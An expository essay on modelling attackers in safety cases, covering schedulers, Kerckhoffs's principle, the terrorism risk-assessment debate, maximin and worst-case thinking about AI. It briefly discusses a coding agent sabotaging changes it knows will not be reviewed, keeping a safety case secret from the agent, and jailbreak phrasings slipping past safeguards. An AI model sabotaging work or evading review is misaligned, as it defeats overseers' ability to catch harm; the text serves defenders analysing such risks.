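When the claim is an upper limit on harm, a scheduler that knows too much can make a safe system look unsafe, but not the reverse. This can still lead to bad decisions. Suppose RobotCorp reviews each of its coding agent's changes with probability 1/10, and a review always catches a harmful change. An agent that slips in ten harmful changes is caught at least once with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If the model lets the agent know whether a change will be reviewed before deciding whether to sabotage it, that probability is 0. A manager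 who trusted that model might cancel the reviews as useless.

### Limiting what the scheduler sees

Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi limit the scheduler by making it select each step by its label. If the analyst gives the steps that follow heads the same labels as those that follow tails, the scheduler cannot pick one step after heads and a different one after tails. It can still choose freely between steps whose labels differ. Labelling the dining cryptographers protocol this way let them prove anonymity, meaning that under any one scheduler, each sequence of announcements has the same probability whichever cryptographer paid.

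Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi also consider a version in which the payer is an open choice with no probability attached. A single scheduler would then choose both the payer and the speaking order, so it would know the payer. They add a second scheduler to choose the payer and assume that the two don't cooperate. A safety case that leaves both the company's and the attacker's decisions open could do the same. Otherwise one scheduler makes all the decisions, so the modelled attacker knows every decision the company makes.

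Garcia and colleagues instead restrict the schedulers to admissible ones, which are meant to base decisions only on what an adversary could have observed. Formally, an admissible scheduler must make equivalent choices after any two histories that contain the same sequence of actions and end in bisimilar states. Two states are bisimilar if each can match whatever the other does next, with the same probabilities.

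This condition suits anonymity, where the aim is to hide which of several people did something that looks the same from outside. It doesn't help the guard, because "guard at door 1" and "guard at door 2" are not bisimilar, since trying door 1 leads to different results in each. An admissible scheduler may therefore treat them differently, and the card plan still loses 1.5. Labels solve this problem if "try door 1" has the same label wherever the guard is.

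*Task-Structured Probabilistic I/O Automata* (Canetti, Cheung and colleagues, 2013) splits the scheduler's job between a task scheduler and an attacker. Tasks are groups of similar actions. "Send the first message", for example, is one task whatever the message contains. The scheduler may choose any order of tasks but must fix it before the run starts, so the order can't depend on coin flips made during the run. The attacker is an ordinary component of the model, such as a message service that eavesdrops and decides what to deliver first. It can adapt to what other components send it but can't see their internal state.

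For an AI system, the preset order could determine which of two servers finishes first, while the attacker component chooses the requests and sees only the system's replies. The analyst has to decide which choices belong to the preset order and which to the attacker, and can err in either direction. Canetti, Cheung and colleagues acknowledged in an early account of the project, *Using Probabilistic I/O Automata to Improve the Analysis of Cryptographic Protocols* (2005), that a scheduler that cannot see the history "significantly limits the capabilities of the adversarial components". A model with such a scheduler can therefore make an unsafe system look safe.

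Restrictions can also hide real leaks. Garcia and colleagues point out that anyone who builds a protocol must also build a scheduler. If a cryptographer who paid takes a moment longer to work out the opposite answer, the speaking order reveals the payer. The proof with identical labels would not cover this leak, because it assumes that timing is independent of the secret. The developer has to check that assumption on the running system.

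Restricted schedulers are also harder to compute with. Andrés notes that for one kind of scheduler with partial information, model checking is undecidable in general, so no program can answer every such question correctly. It makes sense to calculate the full-information worst case first. If the result meets the target, the developer doesn't need to defend any claim about the attacker's ignorance. If it doesn't, the developer can then limit what the modelled attacker knows, giving a reason for each limit.

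### Kerckhoffs's principle

Cryptographers have a long-standing rule for what a designer may assume an attacker doesn't know. In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs published six requirements for military ciphers. The second was that the enemy should be able to steal the system without causing trouble. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, restates this in modern terms as the rule that security must depend only on the choice of keys, and that the designer should treat everything else as public. Part of the third requirement was that keys should be easy to change. Petitcolas concludes from the two requirements that any secret may leak, so a security system should have as few secrets as possible and be able to replace them easily.

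Claude Shannon, in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, made the same assumption in mathematical form. His enemy knows all the possible encodings and the probability of each key, but not the key in use, like the intruder who knows the odds on the cards but not tonight's card. He called the assumption "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic", since one must expect an enemy to find out the system eventually. He compared it to the assumption in game theory that the opponent discovers the player's strategy.

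Shannon also considered the objection that an enemy often doesn't know which type of cipher is in use. He answered by making the type part of the key and giving each type a probability. A developer who relies on attackers not knowing which of two filters is running can likewise model the choice of filter as a random draw. The developer then has to justify the odds and explain how the result stays secret. A filter that never changes corresponds to a cipher with only one key, which Shannon says has no secrecy.

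Under this principle, the attacker in the earlier examples knows the filter's design, its miss rate on each route, the rule for banning accounts and the proportion of work that RobotCorp reviews. It doesn't know which changes will be drawn for review, provided RobotCorp makes a fresh draw each time and keeps the result where the agent can't read it.

Fresh draws matter because attackers learn from their attempts. Suppose the guard draws one card and stays at the same door for two evenings, and an intruder who meets the guard on the first evening can return on the second. The average loss on the first evening is 0.75. By the second evening the intruder knows where the guard is, so the loss rises to 1.5, for a total of 2.25. If the guard draws a new card on the second evening, the total is 1.5.

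RobotCorp's plan to keep its safety case from the agent relies on a secret that would be hard to replace. By Kerckhoffs's standard, the safety argument should still hold if the agent has read all of it.

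## Can a defender put a probability on an attacker's decision?

A worst-case calculation assigns no probability to the attacker's decision. Insurers and many risk analysts prefer to estimate that probability, and RobotCorp could do the same. American risk analysts argued about such estimates from 2008 to 2011, after the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) asked experts how likely terrorists were to make particular decisions.

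### The 2006 bioterrorism assessment

A 2004 presidential directive required DHS to assess the threat from biological weapons regularly, so that the government could decide which defences to pay for. The first assessment, completed in 2006, ranked 28 agents by risk. *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008) describes how it worked. Analysts drew an event tree, which starts with a terrorist group's decision to attack and branches at each later step, such as choosing a target, choosing a pathogen and obtaining it. Dozens of experts on biological weapons estimated the probabilities of the branches. The analysts multiplied the probabilities along each path, then multiplied the result by the harm at the end of that path.

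This is probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers use for nuclear reactors and similar systems. The experts in effect wrote a scheduler for the terrorists, so every branch in the finished tree, including the terrorists' decisions, was a chance event.

DHS asked the National Research Council, a US scientific advisory body, to review the method. In 2008 the Council's committee advised against using the assessment for decisions until DHS had corrected a long list of faults, including mathematical errors. DHS had also reported only relative risks, without the constant needed to convert them back into probabilities, so readers could not check them. The lasting dispute was over the terrorists' decisions. The committee wanted the probability of each decision to be "an output of analysis, not an input". Analysts would enter the terrorists' goals and resources into a model, which would calculate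 the probabilities. The committee concluded that the task needed no alternative to probability.

One reason, according to the National Academies committee's report *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, was that the 2006 tree gave terrorists' choices probabilities that did not depend on how much harm each choice would do. Parnell and colleagues, who all sat on the committee, illustrate this with the September 11 attacks. Experts filling in such a tree beforehand would have given small probabilities to the World Trade Center as the target and to airliners as the weapon. Even thousands of deaths, multiplied by those probabilities, would have looked like an insignificant risk.

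In a tree with many branches, most branches must have small probabilities, but experts make a mistake if they assign those probabilities without considering what attackers want. Suppose an attack is certain and there are 100 possible attacks, one of which would kill 3,000 people while the other 99 would kill 10 each. If experts treat all 100 as equally likely, the expected number of deaths is 0.01 × 3,000 + 0.99 × 10 = 39.9. If the attackers know these figures and want to kill as many people as they can, the expected number is 3,000.

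### The defence of estimated probabilities

A common formula in this field defines the risk from an attack as

risk = P(attack) × P(success, given an attack) × consequences

Analysts call the three factors threat, vulnerability and consequence. For RobotCorp, the threat was the probability that anyone attacks (at most 1 in 40), and the vulnerability was the 1 in 500 chance that a determined attacker gets through. In *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010), Ezell, Bennett and colleagues defended multiplying the three factors as a useful first indicator of risk, and asking experts to estimate the threat.

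They begin by quoting the risk analyst Apostolakis: "Probability is always a measure of degree of belief." An intelligence analyst who gives an attack a probability of 20% is stating a belief, given the available evidence. The analyst can do this even though the terrorists are free to choose, because the 20% describes what the analyst knows, not how the terrorists decide. An engineer's probability that a valve will fail is also a degree of belief, though it is usually based on much more data.

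Ezell and colleagues add that every probability is conditional on what the analyst currently knows, including which defences are in place. They see "no fundamental difference" here between terrorists and natural hazards, though they accept that the conditions may be harder to spell out for terrorists. When the government adds a defence, the conditions change and the experts have to reassess. For example, equipping airliners against shoulder-fired missiles might strongly deter terrorists from using those missiles. They admit that it is next to impossible to find out whether terrorists have noticed a new defence and changed their plans. They suggest showing decision-makers the reassessed risk beside the old one.

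They also argued, on practical grounds, that governments already act on intelligence judgements and that words convey these badly. In 1951 a US intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". State Department staff asked Sherman Kent, one of its authors, what odds he had in mind. He said 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which was considerably higher than they had assumed. Kent then asked the other authors, who had all agreed to the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

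The story is a good reason to write numbers down, but it doesn't show that they can be trusted. An average would have hidden the most important fact, which was that people with the same evidence were 60 percentage points apart.

Ezell and colleagues accept that absolute probabilities are very difficult to get from experts. Rankings are easier to get. An expert who cannot say how likely a nuclear attack is may still judge that terrorists are more likely to use a "dirty bomb", made with radioactive material from a hospital, than an improvised nuclear device, because a dirty bomb is technically simpler. A ranking may be enough for deciding where to spend money, but it can't support a claim with a numerical limit, like RobotCorp's.

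Reassessment is also limited because someone choosing between defences needs to know in advance how attackers would respond to each. Ten optional defences give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations, and no expert will estimate the attackers' behaviour under every one. A model of what the attackers want could produce all 1,024 estimates, which is a practical argument for the committee's position.

### When the attacker reads the estimate

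In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox (2011), who had both served on the Council's committee, disputed the claim that terrorists and natural hazards can be treated the same way. They argued mainly from invented examples. Some of these count against particular ways of estimating probabilities, but not necessarily against using probabilities at all.

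In one, experts rank five attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who has seen the ranking skips the top two, because the defender may be ready for them, and the bottom two, because they may be too unlikely to succeed. The attacker chooses the third, so the attacks ranked most likely never happen, however the experts order the list.

The experts could still predict this attacker correctly in private. If they knew the rule, they could be certain that the attacker would choose the third attack on the published list. But if they published a new ranking with that attack at the top, the attacker would choose a different one. The example therefore rules out only an accurate published ranking. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, however, the experts should not rely on keeping their probability private, since a safety case may leak.

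Publishing a forecast doesn't always give the attacker a reason to depart from it. If the guard in the two-door building announced the card plan and forecast the intruder's 3/4 split, the intruder would have no reason to depart from the forecast, but no reason to follow it either.

Brown and Cox also describe the reverse case, in which an attacker who has little idea which attacks would work picks whichever one the defender's analysis rates most likely to succeed. The analysis then always predicts the attacker's choice correctly, even if it ranks the attacks at random. The defender can easily put an accurate probability on that choice, but a record of accurate predictions would not be evidence of the experts' skill. A defender who understood the attacker's rule could also determine which attack is attempted by ranking it first.

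### When the attacker can find things out first

Keeping the analysis secret does not solve the problem, because attackers do their own research. In one of Brown and Cox's examples, an attack's chance of success changes daily, and the attacker strikes only when it reaches a chosen level. If the chance is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 each day, an attacker who requires at least 0.5 waits two days on average and succeeds 75% of the time. An attacker who requires at least 0.9 waits ten days on average and succeeds 95% of the time.

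The defences are identical in both cases, but the "vulnerability" in the formula is 0.75 for one attacker and 0.95 for the other. This factor is meant to describe the defences, but it also depends on the attacker's patience. An analyst who saw this could assign probabilities to different levels of patience and still use the formula. An analyst who estimated vulnerability from the success rate of past attacks would be assuming, perhaps without noticing, that future attackers will be as patient as past ones.

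Their main example has two possible attacks. Attack A would succeed with probability 0.3 and attack B with probability 0.6, and both sides know this. Without protection, a successful attack kills a million people. The defender can protect heavily against one attack, which cuts the deaths from it to 100,000, or can split its money between the two, which cuts the deaths from either to 200,000. The attacker can carry out only one attack and wants it to succeed.

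A conventional analysis predicts attack B with certainty, because 0.6 is more than 0.3, and recommends defending against B. But suppose that the attacker can first find out for certain whether B would work. With probability 0.6 the answer is yes and the attacker goes ahead. With probability 0.4 it is no, and the attacker falls back on A, which works 3 times in 10. The expected number of lives saved is then:

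- defending against B: 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000
- splitting the defence: 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000

Defending against the more likely attack is now the worse plan. This depends on whether the research can change which attack the attacker chooses. If it could only move B's chances to 0.4 or 0.8 and A's to 0.25 or 0.35, B would look better whatever the attacker found, and the conventional advice would be right.

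Brown and Cox list three pairs of attack probabilities, depending on what the attacker can learn. The expected deaths under each plan follow from their figures:

| What the attacker can learn first | P(attack A) | P(attack B) | Deaths if the defender protects B | Deaths if the defender splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing that would change the choice | 0 | 1 | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would work | 0.4 | 0.6 | 180,000 | 144,000 |
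| Whether each would work | 0.3 | 0.42 | 342,000 | 144,000 |

In the last row the attacker picks A if both would work and gives up if neither would. With Brown and Cox's numbers, a successful attack has probability 0.3 + 0.42 = 0.72, the same as in the middle row (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3) and higher than the 0.6 for an attacker who learns nothing. They nevertheless conclude that the defender's risk is lowest here, since this is the only row in which there may be no attack at all. But the attacker gives up only when every attack would have failed, so research makes this attacker attack less often but never makes the defender safer.

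The example shows that an estimate of the attacker's decision is unreliable if it ignores what the attacker may learn before deciding. This doesn't rule out using probabilities, since the example uses them at every step and the 576,000 is itself an expected value.

A defender who is unsure whether the attacker can test B can also assign a probability, r, to that. The expected number of deaths, in thousands, is 60 + 120r if the defender protects B and 120 + 24r if the defender splits. These are equal when r is 0.625, so the defender should split if r is higher than that. The same question arises for a misuse case, since an attacker may be able to test a jailbreak on a spare account before relying on it.

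Brown and Cox doubt that a defender can always arrive at one correct probability, and they don't recommend estimating r. They would treat all the pairs that fit the known facts as a set of probabilities, then choose the defence whose worst result over that set is least bad. A later section covers this method, called robust optimisation.

### Elite and ordinary attackers

The remaining example concerns records of past attacks. Attack A has succeeded far more often than attack B, so a defender who can afford to strengthen only one defence would probably choose the one against A. But the attackers know something that the defender does not, which is that some of them are well trained and others are not:

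| Attackers | Attack A: successes | Attack B: successes |
|---|---|---|
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |

Attack B works about twice as often as A for both elite and ordinary attackers. It looks worse overall only because nearly all the elite attackers chose A and nearly all the ordinary ones chose B. This is an example of Simpson's paradox. If the defender strengthens A and all the attackers move to B, the overall success rate rises from 29% to 49%, assuming each group's success rate with B stays the same.

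The defender's figures of 46% and 11% accurately describe the past but fail to predict what a new defence will do, because they combine the difficulty of each attack with decisions about who carries it out. An analyst with separate figures for the two groups could predict the new defence's effect using ordinary probabilities. The example is therefore an argument against using an average that depends on a hidden choice.

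It also relies on the 91% figure, which comes from only 11 attacks. Elite attackers chose A a thousand times, which is odd if B is so much better for them. Perhaps they use B only when they find an unusually good opening, like the attacker who waits for a good day. In that case the 91% would fall as more of them switched to B, and the defender's original plan might still turn out well.

### The exchange of letters

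In *Letter to the Editor*, Ezell and Collins (2011) replied that Brown and Cox had merely restated limitations that Ezell and colleagues had already identified. They called it an "obvious fact" that intelligence analysts consider what terrorists know when estimating the probability of an attack. They complained that toy examples did not prove that the alternative methods would work on real problems.

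Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, replied that analysts cannot take account of knowledge they don't have. In the example with elite attackers, an analyst who tried to think like a terrorist but had only the combined figures would still have defended against the wrong attack. In their formal version of the argument, if the attacker can distinguish situations that look the same to the defender, the probabilities of the attacker's actions may be undefined in terms of what the defender can observe.

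This argument goes too far if it means that the defender can't have any probability. A poker player who can't see the other players' cards still puts probabilities on what they hold and on what they would do with each hand. This requires a list of possible hands and some idea of how likely each one is. The defender in the table had no such list of possible attackers, because nobody had realized that there were two groups. The difficulty comes from an omission in the model, and a worst-case analysis with the same omission would also be unreliable.

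Brown and Cox were right that one counterexample disproves a general claim, and a toy example is enough to show that multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence can rank risks in the wrong order. But Ezell and colleagues had called the product a useful first indicator, and a rough indicator can be useful even if it is sometimes wrong. Measuring how often it misranks risks in practice requires real data, which the invented examples don't provide.

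The two sides also disagreed about how well experts predict. Brown and Cox had cited Philip Tetlock's research on political judgement to claim that experts do slightly worse than random guessing when they forecast political events and conflicts. Ezell and Collins pointed to a military programme for forecasting crises, which had targets of 80% accuracy and 70% precision. Brown and Cox quoted an evaluation of that programme in which O'Brien reported that naive models came close to these targets using little more than the recent past and a few facts such as population size. A model that only projects the recent past misses every outbreak and every end of a conflict. The same problem affects forecasts of any rare event, so someone who predicts every day that nobody will attack RobotCorp may be right for years and would still miss any attack that did happen.

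### Beliefs about an opponent in a game

Game theorists had argued over much the same question a generation earlier. In *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, Kadane and Larkey (1982) treated probabilities in games as degrees of belief. In their approach, a player forms beliefs about what the opponent will do and picks the move that is best given those beliefs. They thought that game theory's search for "solution concepts", general definitions of rational play such as the minimax plan, had blurred the difference between advising a player and describing how people behave.

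Harsanyi (1982), in *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, replied that rejecting these concepts throws away the information that the players are rational and expect each other to be rational, which limits what each can sensibly believe about the other. He thought game theory can help players form reasonable expectations even when they are not fully rational.

The two-door building shows where they disagree. Suppose the guard believes that the intruder will try door 1 with probability 0.6. The guard's expected loss is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 from standing at door 1 and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 from standing at door 2, so the guard picks door 2 and expects to do better than the 0.75 that the card plan guarantees. On Harsanyi's view, a rational intruder who expected this reasoning would go through door 1 every time, for a loss of 1. The guard therefore can't consistently assign the 0.6 probability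 and believe that the intruder is rational and expects this reasoning.

A guard who follows Kadane and Larkey can accept this and revise the 0.6. Their approach lets the guard consider the intruder's reasoning, along with any evidence that a real intruder is lazy or badly informed, which a calculation that assumes rationality would ignore. Both sides therefore let the guard hold a probability, but they disagree about how much the assumption of rationality should determine it. A later commentary, *Note—On Choosing Between Rev. Bayes and Prof. Von Neumann* (1983), called the two approaches "virtually first cousins", though with substantive differences that matter to anyone making a decision.

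### Calculating the attacker's best reply

The Council's committee leaned towards Harsanyi's side. One of the models it proposed has three stages: the defender invests, the attacker sees the investment and picks the most damaging attack, and the defender then limits the damage with whatever the investment has paid for. Brown, Carlyle and Wood (2008), in *Optimizing Department of Homeland Security Defense Investments*, give a small example of such a defender-attacker-defender model. With a budget of 3, the defender has these options:

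| Purchase | Cost | Damage from attack 1 | Damage from attack 2 | Damage from attack 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Option 1 | 2 | 10 | 5 | 7 |
| Option 2 | 3 | 6 | 8 | 7 |

Option 2 also provides two kinds of response after an attack. One reduces the damage from attack 2 or 3 by 1, and the other reduces the damage from attack 2 by 2. In the model, the defender must divide its effort between them without knowing which attack has happened. An even split is best, because it reduces the damage to 6.5 for both attack 2 (8 − 0.5 − 1) and attack 3 (7 − 0.5). Attack 1 stays at 6, so the worst case is 6.5. With option 1, the best response still leaves attack 1 at 9, so the defender should choose option 2. If the defender could identify the attack before responding, option 2's worst case would fall to 6.

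The calculation also gives probabilities for the attacker, one half each for attacks 2 and 3. The committee asked for this kind of output, but like the intruder's 3/4 and 1/4, these probabilities are a least favourable distribution, not a forecast. Brown and colleagues suggest using such results to direct intelligence work towards the "most-likely and most-lethal attacks". "Most lethal" is a fair description, but "most likely" is justified only if the attackers want what the model assumes and have similar estimates of the damage.

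The committee assumed that the attacker wants to maximise exactly what the defender wants to minimise, and cited a captured al-Qaeda training manual in support. It accepted that other terrorists may have different priorities, in which case the defender does better than the model predicts, and it called the three-stage model very conservative. Ezell and colleagues objected that models of this type produced attack probabilities entirely from the model, when those probabilities should draw on intelligence about terrorists' intentions.

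Supporters of these models still use probabilities for much of their analysis. Newswise's *Risk Analysts Propose New Ways to Assess Terrorist Risk* (2009) describes one model that Parnell developed with Smith and Moxley at the US Military Academy at West Point. They warn that treating an adversary's decisions as uncertain hazards can change the ranking of risks and may understate them. But they use probabilities to assess adversaries' capabilities, targets' vulnerability and the consequences of an attack.

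### Adversarial risk analysis

Rios and Rios Insua, in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, combine the two approaches. They also calculate the attacker's decision from the attacker's aims, but they don't assume that the defender knows those aims. Standard game theory usually requires each side to know the other's preferences and beliefs, or at least requires both sides to start from the same estimate of them. Rios and Rios Insua consider this unrealistic for terrorism, where both sides try to conceal this information.

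In this method, the defender describes the attacker's preferences and beliefs as ranges, with probabilities over each range. A computer uses those probabilities to draw one set of preferences and beliefs at random, works out which attack would be best for an attacker who held them, and repeats this thousands of times. The probability of an attack is the share of draws in which it is best. Each simulated attacker makes a definite choice, so the probability comes entirely from the defender's uncertainty about the real attacker's preferences and beliefs.

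One example, with invented figures, is about putting undercover marshals on flights. The defender thinks an attacker belongs to class I with probability 0.8 and to class II with probability 0.2. In 10,000 draws for each class, hijacking was the better choice for 84% of class I attackers and 39% of class II attackers. The probability of an attempt is therefore 0.8 × 0.84 + 0.2 × 0.39 = 0.75.

A hijacking attempt succeeds with probability 0.1 if there are marshals and 0.8 if there are none. The defender scores the outcomes as 80 with marshals and no successful hijacking, 0 with marshals and a successful one, 100 with neither, and 10 with a successful hijacking and no marshals. The expected scores are:

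- marshals: 0.75 × (0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 0) + 0.25 × 80 = 74
- no marshals: 0.75 × (0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 10) + 0.25 × 100 = 46

The defender doesn't need a precise probability to make this decision, because marshals are the better choice whenever the probability of an attempt is above 0.31. The defender would therefore also choose marshals if every attacker belonged to class II, or if an attempt were certain. An analyst who finds a threshold like this can argue about whether the probability is above 0.31, which is much easier than defending an estimate of 0.75.

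In this example the attacker doesn't know whether marshals are on board, so the defender also has to estimate what the attacker believes about that. A sophisticated attacker would estimate this by thinking through the defender's problem, which includes the defender's beliefs about the attacker, and so on without end. Rios and Rios Insua follow this chain for as long as the defender has information to add, then end it with a distribution that assumes as little as possible. For class I, they went one step along the chain and treated every probability that the defender might assign to a hijacking as equally likely. For class II, they assumed that the attacker thinks marshals are fairly likely. The analyst should then vary the final assumption, and if the recommendation changes, the defender needs more information before relying on it.

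When the attacker can see the defence before choosing, the same method produces a separate attack probability for each possible defence. Defenders therefore have in advance the reassessments that Ezell and colleagues would ask experts to make after each change. The inputs are still guesses, but they are about what attackers want and believe, and intelligence agencies may have some evidence on that.

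Another of their examples shows how a defender's response to a prediction can change the attacker's decision. A defender has two sites, each with half of its resources, and an attacked site survives with a probability equal to its share of the resources. The attacker doesn't know the shares. The defender believes that the attacker overestimates site 1's share and so will probably attack site 2. The defender can move resources between the sites, but the attacker will see how much it moves. The method's solution is to move 15% of the total from site 1 to site 2. Moving much more would make the attacker suspect that site 1 had become the weaker one.

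After the move, the model gives site 2 a 94% probability of being the target, so the attacked site survives with probability 0.94 × 0.65 + 0.06 × 0.35 = 0.63. An attacker who learned the true shares would choose site 1, which would survive with probability only 0.35. If the defender had left the resources alone, the attacked site would have survived with probability 0.50, whatever the attacker knew.

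## What justifies assuming the worst case, and what does it cost?

In the two-site example, a defender who assumed the worst would have left the resources where they were, in case the attacker learned the true shares. The defender would do this regardless of the evidence about the attacker, and ignoring that evidence needs a justification.

### Three rules that disagree

The mathematician Abraham Wald brought worst-case reasoning into statistics around 1940. His rule, which decision theorists call maximin, ranks each act by its worst possible outcome and picks the act whose worst outcome is best. If p(x, s) is the payoff from act x when the world is in state s, the rule picks the act that achieves

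max over x of min over s of p(x, s)

When outcomes are losses instead of payoffs, the same rule minimises the largest loss and is called minimax. Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, thought the rule reasonable when the states have no probability distribution or have one the experimenter doesn't know. According to Sniedovich, in *Wald's Mighty Maximin*, Wald never gave any other reason for assuming the worst.

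In 1951 the statistician Leonard Savage proposed a variation called minimax regret. An act's regret in a given state is the gap between its payoff and the best payoff any act would have achieved in that state. The rule is to choose the act whose largest regret is smallest.

These two rules can disagree with each other and with the rule of maximising the expected payoff. Suppose a company can release an AI system to everyone, release it with restrictions, or hold it back. It thinks that a serious attack has probability 0.1. The payoffs are profit minus harm, in millions of dollars:

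| Act | No serious attack | Serious attack | Worst payoff | Expected payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone | 10 | −20 | −20 | 7 | 20 |
| Release with restrictions | 6 | −8 | −8 | 4.6 | 8 |
| Hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The maximin choice is to hold back, because its worst payoff, 0, is the highest. Releasing to everyone has the highest expected payoff (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7). The minimax regret choice is the restricted release, because its payoff is never more than 8 below that of the best act.

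Only the expected payoff depends on the 0.1 probability of an attack. The restricted release has the highest expected payoff if that probability is between 0.25 and 3/7 (about 0.43), and holding back has the highest if it is above 3/7. Under each of the other two rules, the choice stays the same whatever the probability.

### How remote is the worst case?

*Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* (Harsanyi, 1975) is a review of *A Theory of Justice* that attacks maximin, the rule the philosopher John Rawls uses in the book to choose the principles of a just society. In Harsanyi's example, someone in New York has two job offers. One is a dull, badly paid job in New York. The other is an excellent job in Chicago, but taking it means flying there on a plane that might crash. Since a poor job is better than death, maximin requires taking the New York job no matter how safe flying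 is, and the same reasoning would rule out ever crossing a street.

Harsanyi's underlying complaint is that maximin violates continuity. In the release example, the probability of an attack could fall from 0.1 to one in a million and then one in a billion, and maximin would still recommend holding back. If the company then removed the attack from its list of possible states, the recommendation would abruptly change to releasing the system to everyone. The decision therefore depends only on whether a possibility is on the list, not on how likely it is.

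The economist Kenneth Arrow made a related objection in 1951, which Sniedovich recounts. One act yields 100 in one state and nothing in the other, while a second act yields 1 in both. Maximin picks the second. Arrow replied that nature has no motive to pick the state where the first act yields nothing, and that no amount of observation would change maximin's choice. If a company applied maximin to a machine part, twenty years of test results would not affect its decision unless they ruled out failure altogether.

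Harsanyi's traveller can rely on accident statistics because planes don't crash in order to kill a particular passenger. If an enemy who wanted the traveller dead knew about the flight and could sabotage it, a crash would no longer be unlikely, and a traveller who maximised expected utility would stay in New York, as a maximin follower would. Harsanyi accepted that maximin works well where it gives much the same results as maximising expected utility. A capable opponent can make the two rules give similar results.

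This reply justifies the worst case as a forecast of what an opponent will do, so it is only as reliable as that forecast. It also addresses only which option an attacker would choose, not whether an attacker exists. Suppose the 0.1 in the release example is the probability that a capable attacker exists, and any capable attacker would certainly find the most damaging attack. The company should then use −20 as the payoff if someone attacks, but it can still multiply that payoff by 0.1, and releasing to everyone still has the highest expected payoff.

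In *Uncertainties in Operations Research*, Hitch (1960), an economist at the RAND Corporation, argued that maximin is rarely the right rule against real enemies. He wasn't sure that it was too cautious in a two-player game where one side's loss is the other's gain (the setting of the minimax theorem), but he thought that real conflicts hardly ever have this form. In other conflicts, a player who uses maximin gives up chances to exploit the enemy's mistakes and may overlook shared interests. His main example was nuclear war, which neither the United States nor the Soviet Union wanted. Persuading the other side not to attack could be worth more than limiting the damage from an attack, but maximin leaves this strategy out.

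Deterrence matters for AI misuse too. A fraudster wants money, and may give up or go elsewhere if the developer traces accounts and reports crimes to the police. A developer that assumes the worst case, in which the fraudster always attacks, can't count these measures as reducing risk unless the tracing also blocks some attacks.

### Six reasons for assuming the worst

People who recommend worst-case thinking about AI often have different reasons for it. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, Shlegeris (2021) distinguishes six and reports Mary Phuong's suggestion to sort them into reasons to believe that things will go badly and reasons to work on the cases where they do.

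Three of the six are mainly about what will happen:

- Someone is optimising against you. If ten clever people check an AI system's proposed actions for hidden traps, a system that wants to cause harm will probably find a trap that they miss.
- Most of the possibilities are bad. Nobody needs to be looking for a bad outcome if a blind search is likely to land on one anyway.
- People plan too optimistically. Shlegeris credits this reason to Ryan Greenblatt. It supports a gloomier forecast, but not necessarily the gloomiest one.

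The other three are mainly about where to spend effort:

- A solution to the hard case also works in easier ones. Cryptographers who design a way to communicate privately assume that an eavesdropper reads every message. They know this is usually false, but a method that survives it will also work when the eavesdropper reads less.
- Extra work may make the most difference in bad scenarios.
- Many unlikely failures can add up. Shlegeris gives the example of a terrorist who joins the team labelling an AI system's training data and corrupts it. He thinks this improbable, but guesses that there are a hundred equally plausible scenarios. If each had a 1% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. It is therefore worth someone's time to prevent even the unlikely ones.

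If the chance of avoiding disaster, p, follows a logistic (S-shaped) curve as safety research progresses, the benefit of a little more progress is proportional to p(1 − p). That is 0.25 when p is 50%, but 0.0099, about 25 times less, when p is 1% or 99%. Someone who thinks disaster unlikely should therefore work on scenarios worse than they expect, while someone who thinks it likely should work on scenarios better than they expect. The point about extra work therefore doesn't always favour assuming the worst case.

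Mixing up the two kinds of reason can distort a safety case. A research team may sensibly spend a year on a scenario with a 1% probability, but a manager shouldn't take that work as a sign that the scenario is likely. The cryptographers' reason is more useful in a safety case, because passing the harder test gives a valid upper limit on harm without a forecast. But a defence that fails the test may still be good enough for the conditions it will actually face.

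### When one bad option is enough

Shlegeris distinguishes processes that optimise against you from processes that don't. An attacker searches for a bad option, so it matters whether one exists at all, but when a process picks options without trying to cause harm, it matters how common the bad ones are.

To test this, suppose there are a million ways to phrase a harmful request, and ten of them get past an AI system's safeguards. The developer finds and fixes nine of the ten. The table gives the chance that someone who tries phrasings at random, without repeating any, gets through at least once:

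| Phrasings tried | Ten gaps | One gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 65% | 10% |
| All 1,000,000 | 100% | 100% |

The fix cuts the risk tenfold for someone who stumbles on a phrasing by accident, but does nothing against someone who can try them all. Both results agree with Shlegeris. But the fix also helps substantially against an attacker who can try 100,000 phrasings, even though that attacker is certainly trying to cause harm. How common the gaps are stops mattering only when the attacker can find any gap that exists. Shlegeris allows for this when he says that bad options are tolerable if they are too hard for an adversary to find. So the developer has to estimate how well the attacker can search, including whether a clever attacker might need only a few tries by learning from each refusal.

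The contrast also helps with AI systems that might themselves be misaligned, meaning that they pursue aims their developers don't want. Training adjusts a model to score well on its tasks, not to be dangerous, so the fact that it could produce a dangerous model doesn't mean it will. If half the models that training might produce were safe, the developer would have an even chance of getting a safe one.

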